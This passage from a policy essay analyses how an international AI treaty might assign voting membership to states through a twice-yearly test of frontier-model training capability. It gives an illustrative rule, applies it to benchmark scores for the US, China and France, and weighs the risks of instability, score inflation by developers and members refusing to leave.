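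Drafters of a test based on computing power would also have to decide whether a data centre counts towards the country where it stands or the country whose company runs it. They would need to set the threshold as a share of the world's computing power, because a fixed number of chips can do more every year. If progress tripled what the same chips could do each year, then three years from now 16 H100s could train a model that takes about 430 today. With a minimum share of 10%, only the United States and China would qualify, and these are the two members of MIRI's proposed founding council. At 5%, the European Union would also qualify if it could count as one member.

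### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration, not an existing proposal. It gives votes to states and defines "holding" as having a company that can train a model near the frontier.

| Element | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A state has a vote if a company whose parent is based there has trained, from scratch, a model that matches the world's best score of twelve months earlier |
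| Measurer | An independent testing institute that uses unpublished questions |
| Interval | Every 1 January and 1 July |
| Entry | Automatic after one pass |
| Exit | Automatic after two failures in a row; the state keeps all its other duties under the treaty |
| Who can block | Nobody can block an entry or exit; two-thirds of all parties can change the criterion, with a delay of one year |

Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 can stand in for the institute's tests. The first review takes place on 1 July 2025.

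| Review | Score to match | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | About 130 | Joins | Joins with DeepSeek-V3 | Probably joins with Mistral Medium 3 (135.4) |
| 1 January 2026 | 142.8 | Passes | Passes with DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | Fails, but keeps its vote |
| 1 July 2026 | 148.1 | Passes | Passes with Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | Fails again and loses its vote |

The first threshold is approximate and based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024. Epoch hasn't scored Mistral's later models, and France would have kept its vote if one of them had scored high enough. China would almost certainly pass again in January 2027 because of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

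Without the words "from scratch" in the criterion, a government with a few hundred chips could download Kimi K2.6, train it a little further and claim a vote. The words "whose parent is based there" exclude Britain, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. A British negotiator would certainly argue that DeepMind should count.

### Instability, gaming and refusal to leave

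The illustrative list changes only once after its first review, whereas the six-month rule, applied to the same scores, would have removed China three times in eight months. Most of the improvement comes from the longer window, though the second chance also helps. If the body used the same test to decide which companies had to submit to inspections, Meta would probably have passed in July 2025 with Llama 3.1, failed in January 2026, and passed again in July 2026 with Muse Spark, but it would have stayed on the list throughout.

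This stability makes membership less accurate. France would still have had a vote in June 2026, even though its best scored model had fallen behind o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024. The twice-yearly timetable can also make newcomers wait. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after the July review. China already had a vote, but a new country with an equally good model would have had to wait until January for one. The institute could offer early tests to avoid this.

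How parties might game the test depends on what it decides. If it decided who had to accept inspections, developers would have a reason to underperform or hide their best models. Under the illustrative rule, every party has the same duties whether or not it votes, so no party gains from a low score. Parties would instead be tempted to inflate their scores. Unpublished questions make that harder, but only if the institute can keep them secret. The prospect of a vote could also encourage a government to subsidise a national developer, as critics of movable nuclear lists would warn.

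The most serious objection is that a member might refuse to leave. Automatic removal works for banks because national regulators have power over them, but nobody could force China to accept the loss of its vote. France might accept the loss, particularly if the body followed Intelsat's example and refunded part of France's contribution. MIRI's condition that a departing state must give up its large chip clusters would give members more reason to stay, but only if other countries could enforce it against a nuclear power.

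The calculation on chips strengthens the objection. If export controls left China dependent on Huawei, it might fall 16 to 19 months behind and fail a twelve-month test. The United States could then remove its main rival from the council by tightening its own trade rules, and China would have good reason to quit a treaty that needed its consent. Chinese negotiators would foresee this and probably demand a permanent seat before signing, and the United States would want one too. The most likely revisable list would therefore have two permanent members and a test for everyone else.
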